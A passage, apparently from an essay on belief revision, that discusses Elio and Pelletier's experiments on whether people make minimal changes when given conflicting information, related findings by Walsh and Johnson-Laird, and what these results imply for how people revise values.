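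Elio and Pelletier report that virtually nobody's answers to all five problems matched any of the four definitions. This is hard to reconcile with their percentages. On each problem, between 78 and 94 per cent of the students chose the more popular answer, so at least 39 per cent must have chosen it on all five. According to the paper's text, exactly that pattern fits one of the definitions, though the labels in its table appear to disagree about one problem. But the popular answers also simply repeated the new information, so the students may not have been comparing it with their old beliefs at all.

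Elio and Pelletier therefore tested 43 more students, offering four choices on each of six problems. One choice kept only what was definite and consistent across the old and new information, and marked everything else as uncertain. Between 30 and 51 per cent of the students chose it on each problem, and it was the most popular answer on four of the six. This choice often discarded information the students had been given. For example, marking two statements as uncertain loses the information that exactly one of them is true.

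In 2009, Clare Walsh and Philip Johnson-Laird reported further experiments in which people departed from minimal change. They argued that people who notice an inconsistency try to explain how it arose, and will change more than they need to for consistency if the explanation requires it.

These results seem to conflict with older findings that people often keep beliefs after learning that the evidence for them was worthless. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes those findings to people not remembering that the discredited evidence was what had convinced them. In Elio and Pelletier's problems, the supporting statements were on the page, so both results are compatible with people being willing to follow reasons they can see.

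The students in these experiments had accepted the beliefs only moments earlier, because the instructions told them to, so the results are a poor guide to how people revise values they have lived by for years. The results do bear on Grüne-Yanoff's argument from cost, since they suggest that people don't always find the smallest change the easiest to make. To study values, researchers could give people a preference and a reason for it, take the reason away, and check whether they keep the preference. Even if most people kept it, that would not show that they ought to.
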